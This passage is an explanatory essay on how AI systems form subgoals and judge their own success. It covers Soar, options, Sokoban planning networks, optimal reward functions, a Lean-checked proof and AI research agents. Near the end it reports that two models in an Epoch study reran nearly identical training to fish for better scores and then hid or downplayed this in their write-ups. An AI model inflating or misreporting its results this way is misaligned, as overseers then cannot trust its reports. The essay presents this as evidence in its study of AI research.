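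In each cycle, some rules propose operators, others compare them, and a fixed procedure selects one for further rules to carry out. An *impasse* arises when this process gets stuck. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) lists three ways this can happen: no rule proposes an operator, several operators are proposed but the rules don't determine which to select, or Soar has selected an operator but has no rules to apply it. Soar then opens a *substate*, a separate workspace whose goal is to resolve the impasse.

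The 1987 report illustrates this with the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one gap. In one position, a tile can move left, right or down into the gap. If no rule favors any of these moves, choosing among them becomes a subgoal. Soar may then look ahead, as its manual suggests, to see where each move leads and form a preference. This subgoal is to find out which move to make, whereas all the robot's subgoals were states of the building.

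Soar also learns from its impasses, through a mechanism its builders call chunking. When a substate produces an answer, Soar stores it as a new rule. The next time a similar situation comes up, the rule fires and there is no impasse, so a practiced agent sets fewer subgoals than a beginner doing the same task. This makes the number of subgoals a system sets a questionable measure of its intelligence, since a surgeon who no longer has to think about how to tie a knot has not become less intelligent. It makes more sense to require that a system be able to form subgoals when its existing knowledge runs out.

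### Options and reward-respecting subtasks

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number it receives as it acts. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, an agent that starts by trying random actions may never reach it. *MIRA* (2026), a paper about a learning agent that gets limited help from a language model, explains that subgoals help by dividing a long task into shorter segments.

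Researchers usually represent such a segment as an *option*, a concept Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option consists of a set of situations in which it can start, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a rule for when to stop. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) give the example of a squirrel storing food. The option can start when the squirrel has acorns in its cheek pouches, the policy is to find a nest and carry them there, and the option stops when the acorns are in the nest. A planner can treat the whole sequence as one action.

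The definition doesn't settle where options come from. A common method is to have the agent practice a subtask, such as reaching a doorway that many routes pass through. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, objected that most such subtasks ignore the reward of the main task, so the agent may learn a way to the doorway that it would never want to use. They proposed that the agent should instead find the option that maximizes the expected value of

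R_1 + γR_2 + … + γ^(K−1) R_K + γ^(K−1) z_i(S_K)

Here R_1 to R_K are the ordinary rewards the agent collects before the option stops at step K, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the value of stopping in the state S_K:

z_i(s) = v(s) + (w̄_i − w_i) x_i(s)

In this formula, v(s) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will get from state s onwards. The agent describes states by *features*, and x_i(s) is how strongly feature i is present in state s. The weight w_i is how much the feature currently counts towards the estimate, and w̄_i is one of the highest values w_i takes over time. The agent therefore gets a bonus for stopping where the feature is strong, as if the feature's weight were w̄_i.

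An agent might have the feature "has an umbrella". If we ignore discounting, an umbrella adds 0.1 to the value of the agent's situation on a dry day and 2 on a wet day. If fetching the umbrella reduces reward by 1.5, it isn't worth fetching on a dry day. But in the subtask the umbrella is worth 2 whatever the weather, so the agent learns how to fetch it and has the skill ready when it rains. If every way of getting the umbrella reduces reward by 3, the best solution to the subtask is to leave it where it is. If the subtask rewarded the agent only for reaching the umbrella quickly, the agent would learn to fetch it anyway.

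Sutton has since made such subtasks part of a proposal for a complete agent, OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The abstract of his NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps the agent carries out continually. It constructs a feature, poses a subtask based on it, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with that model. The designer writes the rule that turns features into subtasks but not the subtasks themselves. Since the agent can build new features out of old ones, nobody has to list the possible subgoals in advance, as the General Problem Solver's designers did when they wrote its operators.

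Sutton thinks that an intelligent agent must work this way. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports his argument that the world is too complex for designers to build in the abstractions an agent will need. He showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and said, "In no way are all possible sub-problems built in." His argument gives a reason to expect that agents will need to set their own subtasks, but no one has yet tested it in a large system. Sutton said he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK because it needs networks that can keep learning reliably, and these don't exist yet.

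### Subgoals in words

Agents based on language models write down many of their subgoals. If someone asks a coding agent to find out why a shop's checkout page fails on some phones, it will typically list the steps: reproduce the failure, find the code responsible, change it, and run the tests. It works through the list using software tools and revises it if a result is surprising. The user didn't supply the steps, and the agent isn't limited to a fixed set of preconditions, since anything it can describe in words can become a subgoal. Developers often instruct such agents to plan, so an agent may be making a list because it was told to, even when it comes up with the items itself.

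A model's written plan may not be what guides its actions, so researchers have also looked for subgoals inside the model. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave an open coding model prompts that listed two to four subtasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They found 122 *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier in the text, whose combined output represents the next subtask. They translated this output into English descriptions of what the model was about to do. Another language model, which gave credit for partial matches, judged that descriptions taken three tokens (words or pieces of words) before a subtask began matched the code that followed more than 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the output from that point into a run in another programming language, the model wrote the same operation in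 that language 96% of the time.

The model doesn't seem to store the subgoal as it writes. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that it repeatedly reads the task from the prompt, compares it with the code so far, and works on what remains. They could switch the model to a different subtask by changing what the attention heads read from the task description partway through. This is quite close to a feedback loop, with the prompt as the set point. But the model would probably do poorly on the disturbance test that separates a torpedo from a clock, because models of this size did not robustly keep working towards a subgoal when something unexpected interfered.

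The prompts listed the subtasks, so the experiment shows that a model can represent and carry out a subgoal it was given, but not how a model forms its own. It also shows that a system can use subgoals well without setting them.

### What subgoals save

The main argument that capable systems need subgoals is that subgoals reduce the amount of search. Suppose a task takes 12 steps, with 10 choices at each step. There are 10^12 possible paths, and a computer that checks a million paths per second would need more than 11 days to check them all. If the computer knows two waypoints on a solution, one after four steps and one after eight, it can search three stretches separately, each with 10^4 paths. That makes 3 × 10^4 paths in total, which take 0.03 seconds to check.

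This comparison is a little unfair, because someone had to find the waypoints. Suppose the computer has 100 candidates for each waypoint. It has to search from the start to every candidate for the first waypoint (100 × 10^4 paths), from each of those to every candidate for the second (100 × 100 × 10^4), and from each of those to the goal (100 × 10^4). The total is about 10^8 paths, which take less than two minutes to search.

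| What the searcher knows | Paths to check | Time at a million per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the start and the goal | 10^12 | 11.6 days |
| Both waypoints | 3 × 10^4 | 0.03 seconds |
| 100 candidates for each waypoint | about 10^8 | 100 seconds |
| 10,000 candidates for each waypoint | about 10^12 | 11.6 days |

If each waypoint has 10,000 candidates, subgoals no longer save any work. They help only if the system can roughly identify which intermediate states are worth reaching.

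A computer can also shrink a search without subgoals. If the goal is a single known state and the steps can be traced backwards, it can search six steps forward from the start and six steps back from the goal until the two searches meet. That takes about 2 × 10^6 paths, fewer than the search with 100 candidates, and nobody has to choose a waypoint. With a rule of thumb that reliably picks the best choice at each step, the computer would need to look at only 120 choices. So the argument shows that a capable system needs some way to cut the search down and that subgoals are a good candidate, but not that they are necessary.

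Current planners often combine several of these methods. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) describes one that searches at two levels. The upper level picks subgoals in the form of *latent* states, which are points in the network's internal code rather than conditions a person has named. The lower level looks for actions to reach them. The paper tests the planner on a long version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. The lower level plans 12 steps ahead with five possible actions at each step, which allows about 244 million sequences. It samples 9,000 of them, in 30 rounds of 300, and each round concentrates on the kinds of sequences that did best in the previous one. The subgoals reduce computation by keeping each stretch short, and sampling reduces it further.

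*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of whether a system can find useful subgoals by itself. An agent had to visit colored locations in a certain order, either in a grid world or with the body of a simulated four-legged robot, and got a reward only if it completed the whole sequence. The researchers first trained a network to predict the actions of expert agents, without telling it what the experts were aiming for. They then added a second network that learned to steer the first, switching every so often between ways of steering. Each way of steering turned out to take the agent to a particular location. When the agent practiced new and longer sequences by choosing among these, it learned tasks on which ordinary step-by-step reinforcement learning failed. The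 researchers had built the tasks out of subgoals, so subgoals could be expected to help, but the system found them without labels.

### Subgoals that interfere

The calculation adds up the work needed for three searches, which assumes that the stretches don't affect each other. A standard counterexample is the *Sussman anomaly*, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which can be split into two subgoals.

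Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that first tries to get A onto B moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to get B onto C. A planner that first tries to get B onto C can do so in one move, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, which the planner has to take apart to reach it. The best solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. It starts on one subgoal, achieves the other, and then returns to the first. A program that finishes one subgoal before starting the next will miss this solution.

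In the 1980s, Richard Korf called subgoals *serializable* if a system can achieve them in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. The two subgoals in the tower problem are not serializable, but they become so if the planner adds "C on the table" as a subgoal and achieves it first. In the search example, a lack of serializability can eliminate the whole saving. If the way the system reaches the first waypoint affects whether it can complete the later stretches, it may have to try every combination of paths through the three stretches, which brings the total back to 10^4 × 10^4 × 10^4 = 10^12.

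A subgoal can also be easy to reach and still slow down planning. Sutton and colleagues showed this with two rooms connected by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other, but between the start and the doorway lies a field of cells that subtract 1 from its reward per step. The option that takes the shortest path to the doorway goes straight through the field, while the reward-respecting option goes around it. The researchers gave a planner accurate models of the four basic moves plus one of these options. With the reward-respecting option, the planner found the value of the best route much faster than with the basic moves alone. With the shortest-path option, it was slower than with no option, because it had to consider five possibilities in each state instead of four, and the fifth was rarely part of a good route.

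Both options have the same subgoal, the doorway, which is sensible because every route to the goal passes through it. They differ in what counts as a good way of getting there. A system that forms its own subgoals therefore also needs some way to judge them, and to add or drop subgoals when they conflict.

### Acting without subgoals

A *reactive policy* maps the current situation directly to an action. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for building machines this way in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his view as holding that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behavior can emerge from loops of perception and action without internal representations.

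For any task with a finite number of fully visible states and fixed probabilities, one could in principle write down the best action for every state in a table. A machine that looked up its actions there would perform perfectly without ever having a subgoal, so perfect performance doesn't logically require subgoals. But this doesn't give an engineer a way to build a capable machine, because the table gets large very quickly. On an open Sokoban board of 64 squares with four identical boxes, there are about 38 million arrangements of the boxes and the player, and a different layout of walls or targets needs a new table. Someone also has to work out the entries, which brings back the search problem.

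Trained networks are a more realistic test, because they compress what would be in the table. Sokoban suits this purpose well, since a careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves later. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a kind of network that plays the game very well, although they gave it neither a planner nor a model of what its moves would do. It learns by reinforcement alone, which researchers call *model-free* learning. The network runs its layers several times before each move, which gives it some time to compute, but it was still a good candidate for showing that a system can do well at a planning task by reacting.

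Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input, to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Across the board, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level.

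Bush and colleagues tested whether the activity the probes picked up affects what the agent does. They designed levels with a short and a long solution and changed the network's activity so that it represented the long one. When they changed the represented route of the player, the agent solved the level the long way in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. When they changed the represented route of a box, it did so in 56 to 81% of cases, compared with 4 to 32% for random changes. So the represented routes do guide the agent's behavior, though the evidence is stronger for its own movements than for the boxes.

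Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, each represent a direction. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network starts path segments at the boxes and at the targets and extends them towards each other, so it has learned something like the two-way search described above. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path replace it. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The reduction was 10.5% when the researchers did this to the 37 other channels, and 41.3% when they did it to 37 random path channels. They also used their account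 to strengthen the connections that extend paths, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level.

The best evidence that these networks form subgoals as well as routes is that they match boxes to targets. Getting a particular box to a particular target is an intermediate outcome that serves the goal of solving the level. The rules don't determine which box goes where, and Bush and colleagues observed the agent changing the match when a better one was available. This seems enough to call the outcome a subgoal that the network has set, but a modest one, since the targets are visible on the board. Neither paper reports the network representing a condition of its own, such as "clear this corridor first", though Taufeeque and colleagues did find separate channels for moves that have to wait until another box has passed.

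Kobayashi and colleagues found subgoals more directly. A linear probe of their network could identify the location an expert agent was heading for, and its predictions became more confident as the expert's moves gave more evidence. But the network learned these subgoals by predicting agents that already had them. The Sokoban networks had no expert to imitate, so they are better evidence that training for performance alone can produce subgoals. It is unclear how far this extends beyond puzzle games. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

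### What the world-model theorem implies

Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that may seem to settle the matter, because it applies to agents of every design. They consider an agent that receives goals in the form of sequences, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the *depth*, n. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The theorem says that one can then work out from the agent's choices, and nothing else, how its environment responds to its actions. If an action leads to a certain result with probability P, the estimate is off by at most

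√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an event has a probability of 0.5, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on sequences of 101 subgoals gives an estimate of that probability that is accurate to within 0.075. With sequences of 10,001 subgoals, the estimate is accurate to within 0.0075.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, to estimate how often pulling a lever opens a hatch, one could have the agent use its first action to choose between two predictions about the next 100 pulls: the hatch will open at most 40 times, or it will open more than 40 times. The agent then pulls the lever 100 times and achieves its goal if its prediction comes true. A competent agent chooses the likelier prediction, so one can estimate the probability by varying the threshold and finding where the agent's choice switches. The agent's policy must therefore contain this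 information, even if its designers never gave it a model.

The theorem shows much less about subgoals than about models. Each goal comes with a set sequence of subgoals, so the agent might never have to come up with a step itself. The closest it gets is choosing between alternatives it has been given. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of prescribed steps or find an engineer and report the fault, and it has to judge which is more likely to work.

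Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table that passed the test would encode the model too. Because the theorem holds for both reactive and planning agents, it can't show that capable agents must plan, let alone form subgoals. It does give reason to doubt that one can build a general agent that doesn't have to learn how the world works. An agent with a good model also has the information it would need to find useful waypoints, whether or not it ever does so.

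The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and a second theorem in the paper shows that these agents need no world model. The main proof also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, which is rarely true outside games. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

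### Which readings of the subgoal demand survive

A highly capable system does not need to set its own subgoals for every task. It can follow steps that people list, as the coding model did, or use a lookup table if there are few enough states. The claim that it needs self-set subgoals is plausible but unproven for long, unfamiliar tasks where nobody has supplied the steps and no simple rule of thumb picks out the right action. Subgoals are very valuable there because searching without them takes so much computation, and the Sokoban network, which looked like a possible counterexample, turned out to contain plans. But two-way search can sometimes save a similar amount of computation without subgoals.

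The evidence best supports the view that subgoals are a convenience rather than a necessity. Well-chosen subgoals let Kobayashi and colleagues' agent learn tasks on which ordinary training failed, and they sped up planning in the two-room world. But in that world, an option that reached a good subgoal by a bad route slowed planning, so the benefit depends on how well the system chooses and pursues its subgoals.

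No experiment can refute the definitional reading, but the mechanisms affect how attractive it is. If selecting from a designer's list counts as creating a subgoal, the General Problem Solver meets the requirement, which then excludes little more than simple controllers. That may be all Freeman wanted to exclude. If a system has to invent new kinds of subgoals, the requirement rules out most of the planners engineers have built, and arguably the Sokoban networks too. Filev's graded version avoids this choice because it can count a system as more intelligent the less its designers had to list in advance. This ranks the General Problem Solver above the cascade, and an agent that can put any subgoal into words above both.

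## How systems judge their own success

A system has to score possible routes to a subgoal to tell good ones from bad, usually long before anyone can tell it whether it has succeeded. A chess player gets one result per game, perhaps after 80 moves, and that result doesn't identify the losing move. A program that evaluated nothing until the game ended would have no basis for choosing one twelfth move over another. A planner has the same problem because it compares possible futures, most of which will never happen.

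Almost any system that learns or plans over more than a few steps needs an internal evaluator. A lookup table can work without one only because whoever filled it in did the evaluation.

### Reward, value and the critic

In reinforcement learning, the *critic* is whatever produces the reward, which is the criterion of success. A *value function*, like v(s) in the formula for reward-respecting subtasks, estimates the discounted future reward from each state.

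Take a corridor with three cells, A, B and C, and an exit after C. The agent gets a reward of 1 for going through the exit and nothing before that. It starts with a value of 0 for every cell. After each step, it moves the value of the cell it has just left halfway towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus 0.9 times the value of the cell it has entered:

V(s) ← V(s) + 0.5 [R + 0.9 V(s′) − V(s)]

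Here s is the old cell, s′ the new one and R the reward. The values develop like this:

| Runs through the corridor | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Very many | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On the first run, the agent learns only about C. On the second run, stepping from B to C brings no reward, but C now has a value, so B gets one too. Over more runs, value gradually spreads back to the start, even though the agent is rewarded only at the exit.

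Now suppose someone bricks up the exit. The agent walks into the bricks from C, stays where it is and gets no reward. But the target is now 0.9 times C's inflated value, so that value drops by only 5% per attempt and takes 14 attempts to fall below 0.5. In the meantime, the agent rates its position highly while achieving nothing. A chess program's forecasts also differ from results in a simpler way, since it may value a good position at 0.7 even though no game can end with that score.

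The agent evaluates its own progress with a value function, and it learned every entry in that function from experience. The standard still comes from the designer, who decided that going through the exit earns a reward of 1.

Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually place the critic in the agent's environment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this seriously misleading for animals, whose reward signals come from their own brains, for example from the dopamine system. They divide the environment into an external part and an internal part that belongs to the animal's body, and they put the critic in the internal part, so all rewards are internal. A criterion can therefore be inside an animal's brain even if the animal had no part in designing it.

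Psychologists distinguish *primary* rewards, which evolution made rewarding, from *secondary* ones, which become rewarding because they predict primary ones. A learned value function corresponds to secondary reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews evidence that curiosity is primary, rather than something animals acquire because exploring has led to food. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. The opportunity to explore also stays rewarding when it doesn't lead to a primary reward, whereas a secondary reward loses its effect if it stops predicting one.

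Evolution therefore seems to have given animals some criteria that are only loosely connected with survival and reproduction. This is a little puzzling, because natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, so we might expect an animal that simply judged its success by its offspring to do best.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and his colleagues turned the puzzle into a search problem. They separate two things that designers normally treat as one. The first is the designer's measure of how well an agent's whole life went, which they call *fitness*, F. The second is the reward function, r, that the agent learns from while it lives. The *optimal reward function* is the r with the highest average fitness:

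r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime, and E is the average over many lifetimes in randomly drawn environments. To test each candidate r, the researchers put a fresh agent into a random environment, let it learn from r alone until its life ends, and score the resulting history with F, which the agent never uses. They repeat this many times and average the scores.

If the candidates include the reward function that copies F directly, the best candidate can't do worse than that copy. The experiments had to show whether any candidate does better, and why.

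In 2009, Singh and colleagues reported the hungry-thirsty experiment, in which an agent moves around a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these locations vary between environments. When the agent eats, it stops being hungry for one time step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at every step. If the walk from the water to the food takes six steps, the agent has about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of arriving still able to eat.

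The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. Agents lived for 75,000 steps. The best reward function looked quite unlike the fitness measure:

| The agent's condition | Fitness gained per step | Best reward found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
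| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions that took thirst into account beat the best one based only on hunger. All of these penalized thirst by giving a hungry agent a lower reward if it was also thirsty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, the difference between the first two rows of the table, and only penalties in a narrow range around that value helped. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for far more of its life, but they made this so rewarding that it didn't eat often enough.

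The corridor suggests why a small penalty is useful. An agent rewarded only for eating has to find the water, drink, reach the food in time and eat before it learns anything. The value then has to spread back from the food to the water, cell by cell. With the penalty, the agent gets a signal as soon as it drinks. In principle, it could have learned the value of water from the hunger-only reward, but its life was too short.

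A second experiment, with boxes instead of water, produced something like play. Food was available only in boxes, and it escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still made opening boxes worthwhile for a hungry agent, by reducing the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01 while a box was half open. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life learning to find and open boxes, and it already knew how when the food appeared. An agent rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then.

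The largest difference came from a third experiment, which Singh and colleagues added in the later paper. A simulated bird hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Each time the bird eats the worm, it reappears in a different corridor. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same cell, but it plans with a model that assumes it can see everything relevant. The researchers searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action repeated after 2 steps earns 0.5, and one repeated after 20 steps earns 0.95.

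| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms typically ate one and got stuck, because its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before. It would have done much better by moving at random. The bird with the best reward function had the same faulty model, but the large weight on novelty made it move through the corridors systematically.

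These numbers show that the best criterion for an agent to use can be very different from the one its designer cares about. They don't show that a search would find features such as thirst or novelty unaided, because the researchers chose which features a reward function could depend on. They say intuition about what would help guided that choice in the worm experiment. The search found the weights, including the surprisingly narrow range for thirst.

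### Limited agents and the outer search

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an agent can do better by aiming at something other than what its designer wants, because the different criterion makes up for the agent's limitations. They tested this on a version of the worm world in which the bird can see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. Looking eight steps ahead is always enough for the bird to foresee a meal.

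At a planning depth of zero, the choice of reward made no difference because the bird moves at random. At depths of eight or more, no other reward could improve on the designer's own criterion, which worked perfectly. In between, a specially chosen reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. But such a reward doesn't remove the bird's limitations. In the version where the worm is hidden, Sorg and colleagues compared the novelty-seeking bird with one that keeps track of where the worm cannot be. Over long runs, the novelty-seeker ate about 65% as many worms as the other bird.

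Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about human desires by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. A person who fully understood how the world works would do best, in evolutionary terms, by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible. Since nobody does, also wanting food and sex helps people leave more descendants. On this account, criteria that differ from the ultimate goal compensate for ignorance, and a more intelligent system would need them less. This is a problem for the view that separate internal criteria are a mark of intelligence.

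This work is also hard to use in support of Freeman's criterion demand because the agents didn't choose their reward functions or compare criteria, just as the rat didn't decide to be curious. A search outside the agents chose the functions by running thousands of lifetimes and comparing the results on F.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that trying every candidate reward function doesn't scale to larger problems. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis proposed a method that instead adjusts the reward function while the agent is acting. The agent uses its current reward function to plan and act. After each action, the method uses the designer's reward to shift the weights of the agent's reward function slightly in the direction that seems likely to bring more of the designer's reward. The method improved the performance of agents that could plan only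 a few steps ahead or had a faulty model.

An agent of this kind revises the standard it judges its plans by, with nobody supervising each change. Whether it meets the demand that a system set its own success criteria depends on how one interprets F. If F is the ultimate goal, the agent meets the demand, because Freeman allowed the builder to prescribe that goal and the agent designs its own criteria for pursuing it. If F is the test of success, the agent does not, because the designer still controls the test, as Albus said. In these experiments F is both, because the goal is to make a number as large as possible. With a goal such as "do good research", the goal and the test can differ more.

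### Lean and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has an unusually good test of success, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a programming language such as Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unreadable.

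A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step of a proof. It accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and from what the proof has already established, however brilliant or plausible the argument looks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day after the release. They had run several independent checkers on it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one checker took about three and a quarter minutes and another took just under 28.

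Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons why it isn't circular for one program to check another's work. Claude is statistical and can make plausible mistakes, while Lean's kernel applies fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top of a file is the famous conjecture. It would accept a proof of a slightly different statement, or one that relied on an extra assumption. People had to check for both, and it helped that others had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that statement. Alpöge proved it using only Lean's three standard axioms.

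The external criterion was public and older than the proof, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could change it. But they also had to judge for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing, because Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but can't show whether it leads towards the Riemann hypothesis. They worked on the problem in earnest from 6 October and tried several approaches before the breakthrough on 15 November.

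Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt, Claude did not resolve the hypothesis but came across another new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Claude volunteered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. The attempt had failed by the criterion in the original request, so Claude needed a different standard to recognize that the result was worth publishing. Claude didn't invent that standard, since mathematicians have long published what they find while working on something else.

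Lean also checks only whether the proof is correct. Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in it. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes researchers' efforts to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow, but no checker can certify that those efforts have succeeded.

### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested how well models do without one. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. They had no internet access and 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The test compared their results with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model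 teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing baseline. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, the permitted part of the method achieved only 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Suppose a useless method scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1 point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 61.5, so the method will appear to have added 1.5 points. The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely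 to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Whatever the cause, the models' reports of their results were unreliable, and people had to check each one. For the reruns, an inability to judge the work can't be the whole explanation, because the models' reasoning was more accurate than their write-ups.

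GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released while Epoch was still working on the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they also fell short of the original. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only difficulty.

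Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked more closely at how agents judge their own work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

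The agents did all the engineering themselves, and both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. Before that, the agents had sought many reviews of their drafts. One reviewer was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One expert complained that the traits in the persona study appeared hand-picked, a word the agent's final self-review had also used.

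Yet the reviews hardly helped. Most gave a rating of "weak reject", which was too mild, and they listed fatal objections alongside trivial ones, so the agents gave both similar weight. When a review criticized the whole design, the agents usually narrowed the claim and added caveats. Neither agent dropped its approach and started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left. When one outside reviewing tool was much more lenient than the rest, both agents gave it too much weight. The internal evaluator had found the main problems, but the part of the system that chose the next step made poor use of its findings.

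Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the self-reviewer was good at its job, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. Suppose that one draft in five is good, and that a reviewer passes 90% of the good drafts and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 100 drafts, it passes 18 good ones and 24 bad ones, so most of what it passes is bad. Estimating how far to trust a reviewer requires both percentages, and two bad papers provide evidence about only the second. In separate tests on standard benchmarks, the same group found that leading models remain poor at telling whether they have succeeded at a task, even as they succeed more often.

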